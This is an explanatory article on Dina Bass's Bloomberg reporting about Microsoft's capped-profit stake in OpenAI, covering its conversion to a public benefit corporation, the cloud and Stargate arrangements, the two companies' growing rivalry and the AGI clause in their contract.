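# Dina Bass's reporting on Microsoft's stake in OpenAI during OpenAI's restructuring

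## Who is Dina Bass, and what did Microsoft hold in OpenAI before the talks?

Dina Bass is a technology journalist who covered Microsoft for Bloomberg News for more than two decades. From 2024 she and several colleagues reported on how Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, renegotiated a partnership that began in 2019. Microsoft had by then committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and held a right to part of its future profits, up to a limit, but owned no shares. When OpenAI set out to become a company with ordinary shares, the partners had to agree how many shares that right was worth. They also reopened other terms, including what Microsoft would lose if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025, with Microsoft owning roughly 27% of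 the company.

### A Microsoft reporter who changed beats

Bass began covering Microsoft in 1999. The first executive she interviewed was a vice president named Satya Nadella, and fifteen years later she broke the news that he would become chief executive. These details come from a staff memo of 6 March 2025 by Sarah Frier and Jillian Ward of Bloomberg News, published in full in *Bass to take on AI beat, Ford to cover Microsoft for Bloomberg* (Roush, 2025). A memo from her employer about her move to a new beat is bound to be warm, but its dates are useful.

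It announced that Bass would leave the Microsoft beat for one on AI infrastructure, covering data centers, the chips inside them, hardware suppliers such as Broadcom, Cisco and Dell, and the politics and money involved. Brody Ford, who covered business software, also took on Microsoft and would work closely with Matt Day.

The talks between Microsoft and OpenAI began before this change and continued after it. An unsigned Bloomberg story about Microsoft's stake from the summer of 2025 may therefore not be by Bass; Ford or Day would be at least as likely to have written it. But Bass did not necessarily stop covering the subject. Fortune, which republishes Bloomberg stories, lists her as co-author of an article on a Microsoft antitrust investigation published six days after the memo, and of one on OpenAI's chip deal with Broadcom that October.

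Only a byline confirms that Bass worked on an article, and other outlets often omit bylines from reprints. The main September 2024 article on OpenAI's conversion had four authors, but the Irish Times reprint credits only Bloomberg. Most of the missing names appear on the author pages at Fortune and NDTV, an Indian broadcaster that also carries Bloomberg copy. The table lists the articles most relevant to the partnership. Some of the dates are reprint dates.

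| Date | Subject | Reporters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2023 | Microsoft says it is not an OpenAI shareholder | Dina Bass, Leah Nylen |
| 10 July 2024 | Microsoft gives up its place on OpenAI's board | Dina Bass |
| 26 September 2024 | OpenAI discusses a for-profit conversion and a 7% stake for its chief executive | Rachel Metz, Edward Ludlow, Shirin Ghaffary, Dina Bass |
| 14 October 2024 | A Microsoft AI vice president leaves for OpenAI | Dina Bass |
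| 28 November 2024 | US regulators open a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft | Leah Nylen, Josh Sisco, Dina Bass |
| 17 January 2025 | US regulators publish findings on the partnership | Emily Birnbaum, Dina Bass, Rachel Metz |
| 29 January 2025 | Microsoft checks whether a group linked to DeepSeek took OpenAI data | Dina Bass, Shirin Ghaffary |
| 12 March 2025 | The antitrust investigation continues under new leadership | Leah Nylen, Josh Sisco, Dina Bass |
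| 13 October 2025 | OpenAI and Broadcom agree a chip deal | Dina Bass, Shirin Ghaffary |

### A right to profits, with a ceiling

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organization. Four years later, its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, more than they expected to raise as a nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) announced a hybrid called a "capped-profit" company. Investors could put money into a new business, OpenAI LP, and each negotiated in advance a cap on their total return. Any returns above that cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected later rounds to have lower multiples.

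The nonprofit's board controlled the business. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

Microsoft joined this structure in 2019. It made its largest single commitment, $10 billion, in January 2023. Shortly before that deal closed, Jessica Mathews and Jeremy Kahn of Fortune (2023) obtained documents describing its terms. Microsoft had already invested $3 billion, $2 billion more than the public knew, so the new money would bring the total to $13 billion. Microsoft could make at most $92 billion from its investment, about seven times what it put in.

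According to the documents, once OpenAI made a profit, a group called "first close partners" would recover their original investment first. Microsoft would then receive 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion. To repay Microsoft, OpenAI would have needed to earn a little over $17 billion, on top of whatever it owed the early partners. At the time, OpenAI was projecting a loss of more than $508 million for 2022.

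Bass and Nylen (2023), in *Microsoft says it's not an OpenAI shareholder*, gave a different fraction, citing a person familiar with the deal who said that Microsoft would receive almost half of OpenAI's financial returns until it reached a set cap. Perhaps the terms changed between the draft and the signing, or perhaps 75% and "almost half" apply to different stages of repayment. The companies kept the agreement confidential, so the difference can't be settled from either article. Even the US government's study of the partnership two years later described the $92 billion cap only as "reportedly" agreed, and it listed the Fortune article among its references.

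Microsoft reportedly added $750 million in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, bringing its total to $13.75 billion. In January 2025, Microsoft said its contract with OpenAI ran through 2030.

Microsoft's right to part of OpenAI's profits differed from owning shares. A shareholder owns a fraction of the whole company, so the holding doubles in value if the company does, and the owner can often sell it at the higher price even if the company has never made a profit. Ordinary shares usually carry votes as well. Microsoft's right paid out only if OpenAI became profitable, stopped at a ceiling, and gave it no say in electing the board. Its one advantage over a share was that Microsoft would be among the first to be paid. Few shareholders collect 75%, or even half, of a company's profits until they have their money back.

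### Influence without ownership

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave Microsoft only minutes' notice. Nadella then helped force the board to reinstate him, and at one point Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues. Bass and Nylen took the episode as evidence that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but lacked control. That seems right, since Microsoft could make it very hard for the board to stand by its decision but could not prevent it.

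Afterwards, Microsoft's executives argued over whether to ask for a board seat. Some feared it would attract regulators' attention, but the company decided that watching over its investment mattered more. It took an observer seat, which let it attend board meetings but not vote.

On 8 December 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority said it was gathering views on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Bass and Nylen reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was making preliminary inquiries. In its defense, Microsoft said that it "does not own any portion of OpenAI" and was only entitled to a share of its profits. A person familiar with the matter said Microsoft had not reported the deal to the FTC because the deal did not amount to control under US law, and because US merger rules did not require companies to report acquisitions of non-corporate entities, whatever their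 value.

European authorities mostly accepted that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, but not that it was just another investor. Germany's regulator found that the investment would give Microsoft a "material competitive influence" over OpenAI, and did not review the deal as a merger only because OpenAI did little business in Germany. The European Commission decided against a formal investigation because the deal fell short of a takeover, according to people familiar with the decision cited by Bloomberg's Stolton (2024). The UK inquiry ended in March 2025 with a similar finding, which McKay's *UK Competition Watchdog Clears Microsoft-OpenAI Partnership* summarized as "material influence" without control.

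By then Microsoft had given up its observer seat on OpenAI's board. Bass (2024), in *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny*, quoted the letter in which Microsoft told OpenAI that it was confident in the new board and no longer thought its "limited role as an observer" necessary. Apple, which had been due to take a similar seat, would not take it. Bass's article presented the decision in the context of regulatory pressure, but the letter gave only the board's progress as a reason. Microsoft had never had a vote, but by leaving it lost its direct view of the board's discussions. OpenAI offered its partners and investors regular meetings instead.

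The fullest official description of what Microsoft held came from an FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, published on 17 January 2025. It drew on documents that the FTC had required Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and the AI company Anthropic to provide. According to the report, much of Microsoft's hold on OpenAI came through computing. OpenAI had used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider since 2019 and had committed to spend "billions" on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft loosened the exclusivity within days of the report's release. The staff called the spending pattern "circular spending". An investor provides money that the startup must largely spend on the investor's own services, which limits what the investor can lose.

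Microsoft also had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, which few minority shareholders have. The staff quoted Nadella as saying during the crisis of November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation" by itself.

Birnbaum, Bass and Metz covered the findings the same day in BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft-OpenAI Partnership Raises Antitrust Concerns, FTC Says* (2025). They opened with the worry that Microsoft could extend its dominance in cloud computing into AI, and that large technology companies might acquire their AI partners outright. They also reported that much of Microsoft's investment had taken the form of credits for its Azure cloud. Microsoft's deputy general counsel, Rima Alaily, replied that the partnership had enabled one of the world's most successful AI startups and encouraged thousands of others.

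The FTC staff removed names to protect business secrets, so the cloud company they described as receiving weekly revenue data from its AI partner, or as planning to train its own models on the partner's output, could have been Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The Bloomberg story made this clear about the revenue data. Its headline was looser than the report, in which the staff said that the views were their own and not necessarily the Commission's, and that they had not assessed whether anyone broke the law. A case could come instead from the FTC's separate antitrust investigation of Microsoft, which Nylen, Sisco and Bass had reported in November 2024, according to NDTV's listing.

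### The conversion, and the 7% that never came

In late September 2024, Metz, Ludlow, Ghaffary and Bass reported that OpenAI was considering becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with ordinary shares that must also weigh a stated public purpose. Their article, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discusses Giving Altman 7% Stake in For-Profit Shift* (2024), relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks. They also reported that Altman, who had taken no equity, might receive a 7% stake, worth about $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation OpenAI was then seeking from investors.

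The reporters hedged the second claim. The full text in The Irish Times (2024) says the stake was still under negotiation and "could change or not materialise". It also credits Reuters with reporting the plan first.

Altman responded at a staff meeting on 26 September, saying that there were no plans to give him a "giant equity stake". This did not necessarily contradict Bloomberg's story, because a company can discuss a stake without planning to grant one, but Fortune (2024), which took the remark from a CNBC report, treated it as a contradiction. Altman received no equity when OpenAI completed its conversion in October 2025, according to a Reuters report carried in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman to Receive No Stake in OpenAI's New Structure* (2025). A year later he confirmed that he still held none directly, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by the startup accelerator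 Y Combinator. He now called refusing the stock a mistake because it had made people trust him less, according to the Next Web journalist Cristian Dina's report on a Vanity Fair interview, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (2026).

The other half of the September story proved correct. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that everyone with equity in the corporation now owns the same type of stock, which rises and falls in proportion to the company's value.

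Microsoft's old right was hard to express as a shareholding because shares in a company have to add up to 100%, and a capped claim on future profits does not come with a percentage. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024. Microsoft's $13.75 billion, counted as cash paid in, would have been about 9% of that. The $92 billion cap, counted as if OpenAI were certain to pay all of it, would have been about 59%. Neither figure is sensible, since the first leaves out how early Microsoft invested and the second counts a distant maximum as money in hand. OpenAI was expecting to lose $5 billion that year, so any figure in between depended on guesses about when profits would arrive and how large they would be.

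OpenAI hired Goldman Sachs to argue its case and Microsoft hired Morgan Stanley, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Confino (2024) summarized in *Microsoft and OpenAI are haggling over the tech giant's stake*. Confino expected Microsoft to bargain over its governance rights as well. If Microsoft received ordinary shares, it could no longer defend itself to regulators by saying, as it had in December 2023, that it owned no portion of OpenAI.

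## How did Microsoft's hold on OpenAI's computing loosen, and how did the partners become rivals?

Microsoft and OpenAI settled computing first among the reopened terms. On 21 January 2025, while the question of equity was still open, OpenAI announced Stargate, a joint venture with the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle to build AI data centers in the United States. They planned to spend $100 billion at first and $500 billion within four years. Microsoft, until then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, took part only as a technology partner, like the chip companies Nvidia and Arm.

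### Why Microsoft was not paying for Stargate

Within two days, Bass explained Microsoft's small role in Stargate in *Microsoft set to benefit from Stargate joint venture with zero investment*. She has the sole byline, though a later version, BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft Poised to Benefit From Stargate JV With Zero Money*, also credits Matt Day and Rachel Metz with assistance.

Bass reported that in 2023 Microsoft was close to investing tens of billions of dollars more in OpenAI. Altman was also asking Microsoft to help fund a huge expansion of AI infrastructure, together with investors in Asia and the Middle East. After OpenAI briefly fired Altman that November, Microsoft dropped the investment plan, and Nadella lost his enthusiasm for contributing very large sums.

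In October 2024, Microsoft invested $750 million in OpenAI, only about 11% of a $6.6 billion round. Altman looked for other partners, but OpenAI's contract required it to get all of its cloud capacity from Microsoft through 2030, and Microsoft no longer wanted to pay for as much capacity as he wanted to use.

Several people told Bass about the 2023 plan, which the New York Times had reported earlier, but only one of them said the firing ended it. That claim is plausible, since Jeremy Kahn also reported, in a long account of Microsoft's AI strategy more than a year later, that the episode left Nadella shaken and looking for ways to hedge. But the firing may have prompted Microsoft to stop without being the only reason. Bass also mentioned that Microsoft's AI spending was paying off more slowly than Wall Street wanted, which gave the company another reason for caution.

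Kahn (2026), in *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race*, emphasized OpenAI's constant demand for more computing, whereas Bass emphasized Microsoft's reluctance to finance it. Both can be right, since a supplier looks reluctant to a customer whose demands keep growing. Kahn also listed disputes unrelated to data centers. Microsoft thought OpenAI was slow to share innovations as its contract required, and OpenAI was selling AI directly to the same companies to which Microsoft was trying to sell its Copilot assistants.

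### From exclusivity to a right of first refusal

On the day of the Stargate announcement, Microsoft published a blog post about its new agreement with OpenAI. The main change, as quoted by GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, was that Microsoft would have a right of first refusal on new capacity instead of exclusivity. OpenAI would have to offer Microsoft any new computing business before taking it to a rival.

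The two arrangements differ most when Microsoft does not want the business. Under exclusivity, Microsoft could decline to build a data center and also stop anyone else from building it for OpenAI, because OpenAI could not go elsewhere unless Microsoft waived its rights. Under a right of first refusal, Microsoft has to either supply the capacity or let Oracle do so.

Bass wrote that the change allowed OpenAI to use rival clouds "with Microsoft's permission", which is closer to a veto than to a right of first refusal. She may have been combining that right with a separate permission announced in the same post, Microsoft's approval of OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, mainly for research and for training models.

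Microsoft gave up exclusivity only on new computing capacity, and OpenAI made what Microsoft called a "new, large Azure commitment" at the same time. Azure remained the only cloud selling OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. Microsoft could still use OpenAI's technology in Copilot. The right of first refusal lasted only nine months, until the partners' October 2025 agreement removed it.

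### Did Microsoft save money?

Bass argued that Microsoft had benefited from the change. It kept its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's models, even if OpenAI trained them in data centers that SoftBank or Oracle had paid for. It was also the largest investor in OpenAI, which other people's money might now make more valuable. And it could let its competitors cover part of the cost in a year when it had already pledged $80 billion in capital spending.

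If Oracle builds a data center and OpenAI uses it to sell more subscriptions, Microsoft collects its share of those sales without buying any chips, but it loses the money OpenAI would have paid to rent the same capacity from Azure. Bass's evidence that Microsoft considered this a good trade came from people familiar with the company's thinking, who were unlikely to describe it as a defeat.

Microsoft's total spending did not fall afterwards. According to Kahn, it spent $88.2 billion in the fiscal year for which it had pledged $80 billion, and it forecast about $190 billion for 2026. Bass had claimed only that Microsoft could pass on some of its costs, and that could still be right, because Microsoft might have spent even more without Stargate.

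Demand for AI computing grew so quickly that Microsoft had built too little capacity and could not turn its orders into revenue as fast as it had hoped. "I thought we were going to catch up," its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors on an October earnings call. "We are not." Capacity had looked like a burden worth sharing in January 2025, but a shortage of it later limited Microsoft's sales. Some of the data centers the company was glad to leave to others might have been worth owning. Still, OpenAI was itself one of the largest sources of demand, and Microsoft's shortage would probably have been worse if it had also tried to supply everything OpenAI wanted.

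Microsoft later took some of the costs back on. By spring 2026, OpenAI had in practice given up on the Stargate joint venture and preferred to lease capacity through separate deals, according to Financial Times reporting summarized in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. The three partners had argued for months over who would control the sites. When OpenAI put its project in Narvik, Norway, on hold, Microsoft took over the lease and agreed to rent computing there to OpenAI. Microsoft also stepped in on other projects that OpenAI had dropped, though Tom's Hardware named only Narvik. One person involved in the projects preferred Microsoft as a tenant because it was "more creditworthy".

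In January 2025 one of Bass's sources said Microsoft might later invest in an OpenAI infrastructure project, possibly Stargate itself. The Narvik deal came close to such an investment, but on terms that suited Microsoft better. Microsoft has to pay for the lease, and it risks a loss-making customer no longer paying rent. But it controls the site and could presumably find another customer while capacity is scarce.

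### Competing for staff

By the time of Stargate, Microsoft had spent almost a year preparing to depend less on OpenAI. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, along with most of the staff of his startup, Inflection AI. Inflection competed with OpenAI and had raised $1.3 billion the previous summer, but Suleyman told Bass that its chatbot, Pi, had not found an effective business model.

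In *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind’s co-founder*, Bass (2024) called the hiring another significant step in building Microsoft's own AI outside its relationship with OpenAI. She pointed to Microsoft's $16 million investment a month earlier in Mistral, a French rival of OpenAI. Nadella told Altman about the new team only the day before the announcement. OpenAI congratulated the new arrivals but also said it would keep developing its own products, such as ChatGPT.

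The executives described a much less threatening job for Suleyman. In the memo that Microsoft (2024) published, Nadella said Suleyman's new organization, Microsoft AI, would focus on Copilot and other consumer products and research. Suleyman told Bass the world already had several excellent models and the real difficulty was turning them into products. Two years later Kahn called the hiring Microsoft's "Plan B", a $650 million deal meant partly to give it advanced models of its own as insurance against OpenAI. Bass's interpretation was closer to Kahn's account than the statements she quoted were.

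Staff also moved the other way. In October 2024, Sébastien Bubeck, a Microsoft vice president, left after ten years at the company to work on AGI at OpenAI. Bass (2024), in *Microsoft artificial intelligence VP Bubeck to join OpenAI*, noted that Microsoft was now both OpenAI's largest investor and its rival. Microsoft said it looked forward to continuing the relationship through Bubeck's work at OpenAI.

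Bubeck had led Microsoft's work on small language models, which try to match larger systems while costing less to run. The partnership agreement prohibited Microsoft from training models above a certain size, according to Kahn, and reportedly also from building AGI on its own. Suleyman told Kahn that Microsoft had been "very much only able" to train small ones. Losing Bubeck was therefore more serious than it may have looked, because he specialized in the only kind of language model Microsoft was free to develop.

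### Nadella's defense in Businessweek

In May 2025, after Bass had moved to the AI infrastructure beat, she and Austin Carr published a long feature about Nadella in Bloomberg Businessweek. It opened at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, when the Chinese startup DeepSeek had just released its R1 model. Nadella set up a virtual war room to respond. According to the opening, as reproduced in OODA Loop's *Microsoft's CEO on How AI Will Remake Every Company, Including His*, work that cost $1,000 through OpenAI cost $36 through R1, and anyone with a powerful enough computer could run versions of the model for free. Nadella told the reporters that R1 was the first model he had seen "post some points" against OpenAI.

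Microsoft quickly offered R1 to its own cloud customers, though Bass and Shirin Ghaffary reported that same month that it was checking whether a group linked to DeepSeek had taken data from OpenAI. In March Microsoft added a second DeepSeek model at half the price of OpenAI's equivalent, and its teams were testing whether Copilot could send some questions to DeepSeek or other models. Carr and Bass concluded that Nadella now put selling customers whatever AI they wanted ahead of loyalty to OpenAI.

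Nadella also had to explain why Microsoft was building its own MAI (Microsoft AI) models when it already had OpenAI's. The next one, MAI-2, would be less intelligent than OpenAI's best and was meant to be as cheap to run as possible. "MAI is not a clone," he said. Microsoft was in effect paying for OpenAI's research and had rights to the results, so he thought it would have been "stupid" to repeat the work.

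This makes economic sense because a company that can already use the most capable model gains little from spending billions on a copy, but can save a lot by giving easy questions to a cheaper one. But Nadella presented the choice as good judgment when it was partly a restriction. Suleyman later said the contract limited the size of Microsoft's models, which would have prevented Microsoft from building a copy of OpenAI's best model. Microsoft's first attempt to reach the public, MAI-1 preview, began testing in August 2025, but it placed well down the performance rankings and never had a wide release.

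Copilot was the other sore point. Carr and Bass wrote that in 2022 Microsoft had OpenAI's technology and was tinkering with features such as meeting summaries while OpenAI put a simple chat window around the same technology and created ChatGPT. Nadella then ordered his teams to combine their scattered AI features into one assistant, but the versions in different programs behaved so differently that a former design leader said it "felt like there were 13 different Copilots". A former Copilot manager estimated that three-quarters of the hundreds of people in his organization paid for ChatGPT themselves. Both were unnamed former employees who may have had grievances. But according to the research firm Sensor Tower, Copilot was not in the top 200 on Apple's US App Store on the January day when DeepSeek overtook ChatGPT for first place.

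Nadella answered that people had once said the same about Zoom and video calls, and that Microsoft "won that in the enterprise". The technology writer M.G. Siegler seized on this remark. Siegler, in *Microsoft Zoom, Zoom, Zooms to the Defensive About AI*, could hardly recall a recent profile that made its subject sound so defensive, and took Nadella's appeal to his contract as a sign that the partnership was in trouble. Siegler's better point was that the Zoom comparison did not answer the question. App Store rankings measure mostly what consumers choose for themselves, whereas Microsoft beat Zoom among businesses, where it could rely on existing relationships and sell its products together. Siegler expected Microsoft to do well with businesses again but not with consumers. (He disclosed that he had once invested in Slack, which also lost ground to Microsoft's Teams.)

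The consumer figures have supported him so far. Kahn reported that a year into Suleyman's tenure, Copilot was stuck at about 20 million weekly users, while ChatGPT was growing toward 900 million. Businesses were more willing to pay, but less so than Siegler's argument might suggest. By spring 2026, about 20 million of the 450 million users of Microsoft's office software paid for Copilot, and a quarter of those paying users had signed up since the start of the year.

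### Where the rivalry stood in late 2026

The restructuring freed Microsoft to train larger models and to work more closely with OpenAI's competitors. In November 2025, Microsoft committed up to $5 billion to Anthropic, whose Claude models now power parts of Copilot. OpenAI also moved closer to competing with Microsoft in February 2026, when it launched Frontier, a platform that lets businesses build and manage AI agents, much like Microsoft's own new tools.

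Suleyman wanted Microsoft to be able to do without OpenAI before 2030. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology expire in 2032. Ali Farhadi, who was leading the company's Superintelligence team by August, described the same long-term aim of "self-sufficiency" to Foley (2026) in *Microsoft 2.5*. In June Microsoft introduced MAI-Thinking-1 and said testers preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026).

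In May 2026 Suleyman said catching up with the leading laboratories would take two to three years. Five months later he told staff that a new model, MAI-Base-2, was already better than the one underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing. Business Insider reported the remarks, and the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) relayed them in *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026). Despite its name, this was not the model Nadella had described to Carr and Bass in 2025, since Microsoft had only just finished the first stage of its training. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, but uses only 80 billion at a time.

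Suleyman based the comparison on technical information that Microsoft held about OpenAI's models. Microsoft was using knowledge from the partnership to measure itself against a competitor. It was also criticizing a company in which its stake may have been worth more than $100 billion.

In November he made a more modest claim in public. MAI-2 Base, as he now called it, scored 0.819 on a test that OpenAI had proposed for comparing models. The test measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The score was "in the same ballpark" as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to Faisal (2026) in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, but OpenAI's newest models did better, scoring below 0.8.

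Both of Suleyman's comparisons also concerned base models, which haven't yet had the further training that makes them useful in products. When Suleyman joined Microsoft, Nadella told Bass that this training "may be everything". Microsoft is working on it too, and Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) announced a family of its own models the same month.

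In August, Corden (2026) reported in *Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* that Microsoft's filings suggest about 70% of its AI revenue still depends on its rival OpenAI.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to some customers that OpenAI refuses to serve. OpenAI does not sell its models to companies in China, citing fears of misuse and intellectual property theft, but Microsoft can resell them under its own policy. *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year with Microsoft, mostly on OpenAI's models. That is under 3% of the $37 billion in annual AI sales that Microsoft was heading for in March, so ByteDance can be the biggest AI customer only if OpenAI itself is not counted.

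On 18 November 2026, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported that Microsoft was in advanced talks to add roughly $500 million to ByteDance's contract. OpenAI was angry about the deal. According to a summary of the story, *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026), OpenAI had been complaining to Microsoft for months that Chinese firms were "distilling" its models, or using their answers to train competing ones. The Information did not report that ByteDance had done this. In *字节跳动拟追加5亿美元微软云服务合同*, 吕 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Microsoft believed ByteDance used the models mainly for tasks such as software development.

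OpenAI objects to the risk of a new competitor as well as to lost sales. If a Chinese company trained a competitor on OpenAI's models, Microsoft would have earned the cloud revenue and OpenAI would face the competitor, although Microsoft, as a large shareholder, would bear some of that loss too. The US House committee on China asked Microsoft for a briefing the same day. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, called it unacceptable for a company with Pentagon contracts to supply ByteDance with advanced AI (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). As of 19 November, Microsoft and ByteDance had not completed the deal.

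## What did Microsoft want before it would approve the restructuring?

By spring 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on new terms for computing but not on equity. On 5 May, after months of public pressure, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business, though the business would still become a public benefit corporation. The same day, Bass and Ghaffary reported in *Microsoft is key holdout for OpenAI restructuring plan* that Microsoft had still not approved the restructuring.

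Bass was two months into her new beat. A reprint in The Edge Singapore names both reporters, and Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Said to Be Key Holdout for OpenAI Restructuring Plan* (2025) confirms the date.

### The biggest holdout

Several people familiar with the matter told Bass and Ghaffary that Microsoft wanted any new structure to adequately protect its $13.75 billion investment. They said Microsoft was the biggest holdout among OpenAI's investors and was still negotiating the details.

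Other claims in the article had fewer sources. Two people said only OpenAI insiders, Microsoft and other early investors had a direct say in approving the restructuring. One said Microsoft was the only investor OpenAI was negotiating with. One, possibly the same person, said the talks covered licensing and revenue sharing as well as equity. Microsoft declined to comment, and OpenAI said it looked forward to settling the details "in the near future".

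Earlier reporting makes the claim about licensing and revenue sharing more credible than a single source would. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*, The Information reported in December 2024 that the partners were discussing Microsoft's equity, its cloud exclusivity and its 20% share of OpenAI's revenue.

Bass and Ghaffary pointed out that Microsoft's licensing and revenue-sharing agreements set it apart from other investors, which helps explain why OpenAI would negotiate with it alone. The Financial Times added another reason the following week, in a report that The Irish Times carried. OpenAI's newer investors had contracts that already set out how much equity they would receive on conversion, so they had little to negotiate. Microsoft's 2019 contract had no such formula, as far as anyone has reported. Neither newspaper explained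 how OpenAI planned to win over the other early investors, who also had a say.

Bass and Ghaffary did not report how large a stake Microsoft wanted or what protection it would consider adequate. They did mention that OpenAI was limited in what it could offer, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware were overseeing the conversion and OpenAI needed a fair valuation of the nonprofit's stake. Any share Microsoft received had to come from the nonprofit, the employees or the other investors.

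### What each side could threaten

If Microsoft withheld approval, its contract would run until 2030 with its license, revenue share and right to future profits intact. It was threatening to stall the talks this way, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarizes reporting by The Information.

Some evidence about Microsoft's formal powers came out a year later, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft had obtained a right to participate in "major decisions" by OpenAI that affected how it commercialized the technology, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). It is unclear whether this is the right that let Microsoft hold up the restructuring.

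OpenAI was under more pressure than Microsoft to complete the restructuring. It had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and a further $40 billion in March 2025, and the Financial Times reported that these investors could take back some or all of their money if the conversion failed. In 2019 OpenAI had told investors to regard their funding "in the spirit of a donation", but a person close to the company said that raising so much under the capped-profit structure was "not achievable".

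SoftBank was the investor that mattered most. Altman told reporters on 5 May that it was ready to invest its full $30 billion even with the nonprofit in control. Reports disagreed about how much of this money depended on the conversion:

- SoftBank could withdraw $10 billion if the partners had no deal by the end of 2025, according to a later Financial Times story summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's restructuring stalls as talks with Microsoft over API access*.
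- Outlook Business' *Microsoft Talks Deeper Tech Collaboration as OpenAI Eyes Google, Oracle Backing* gave $20 billion, with the same deadline.
- SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) described SoftBank as having reportedly approved $22.5 billion that October, on condition that OpenAI completed the restructuring.

Even the lowest figure was close to OpenAI's annualized revenue, which was then about $12 billion.

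Microsoft could withstand a delay, but its threat was limited because if OpenAI lost its funding, Microsoft would hold a right to the profits of a failing company whose models it had built into its own products. A person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that Microsoft still wanted the conversion to succeed. But a senior Microsoft employee complained that OpenAI wanted Microsoft to provide money and computing and "stay out of the way".

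On 16 June the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had considered pressuring Microsoft in turn, by publicly accusing it of anticompetitive behavior and seeking a federal review of the contract. Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025) noted that this "nuclear option" could backfire by bringing closer government oversight of OpenAI too. But the timing would have been awkward for Microsoft because the FTC was already investigating it.

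The same Journal story described a dispute over Windsurf, a coding startup that OpenAI had agreed to buy for $3 billion. The contract gave Microsoft access to all of OpenAI's intellectual property, and OpenAI did not want that to include Windsurf's, according to Jackson (2025), in *Microsoft Wants a Larger Stake in OpenAI Amid For-Profit Restructuring*. If Microsoft was right that the contract would cover Windsurf, the purchase would give Microsoft the technology of a competitor to its own coding assistant, GitHub Copilot.

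### How the AGI clause worked

OpenAI's other source of leverage was the AGI clause, under which Microsoft would lose some rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was reached. When the partnership began in 2019, OpenAI said it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects this and later public statements. Its main point is that a contract depending on AGI needs a more concrete test than OpenAI's general definition.

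Originally, OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had "attained AGI", as Fortune (2024) reported. So Microsoft could lose its rights through the decision of a board on which it had no vote.

When Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, the partners added a second test, called "Sufficient AGI". According to The Information's reporting, the test worked like this:

1. OpenAI's board would judge whether its AI was capable of generating the maximum profits to which its investors were entitled.
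2. Microsoft would have to approve the method the board used to make that judgment.
3. If the AI passed, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end, even if OpenAI had not yet earned the money.

The Information had first reported the profit threshold in December 2024, putting it at about $100 billion for OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft. Slashdot's headline called AGI a "$100 Billion Profit Milestone", which is misleading because the test concerned what a system could earn rather than profits already made. At the time, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. OpenAI would therefore have needed many years to pass a test of actual profits, but could have passed one based on forecasts much sooner. Those forecasts would have depended on guesses about prices, competitors and computing costs,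 and Microsoft could have objected to the method behind any of them.

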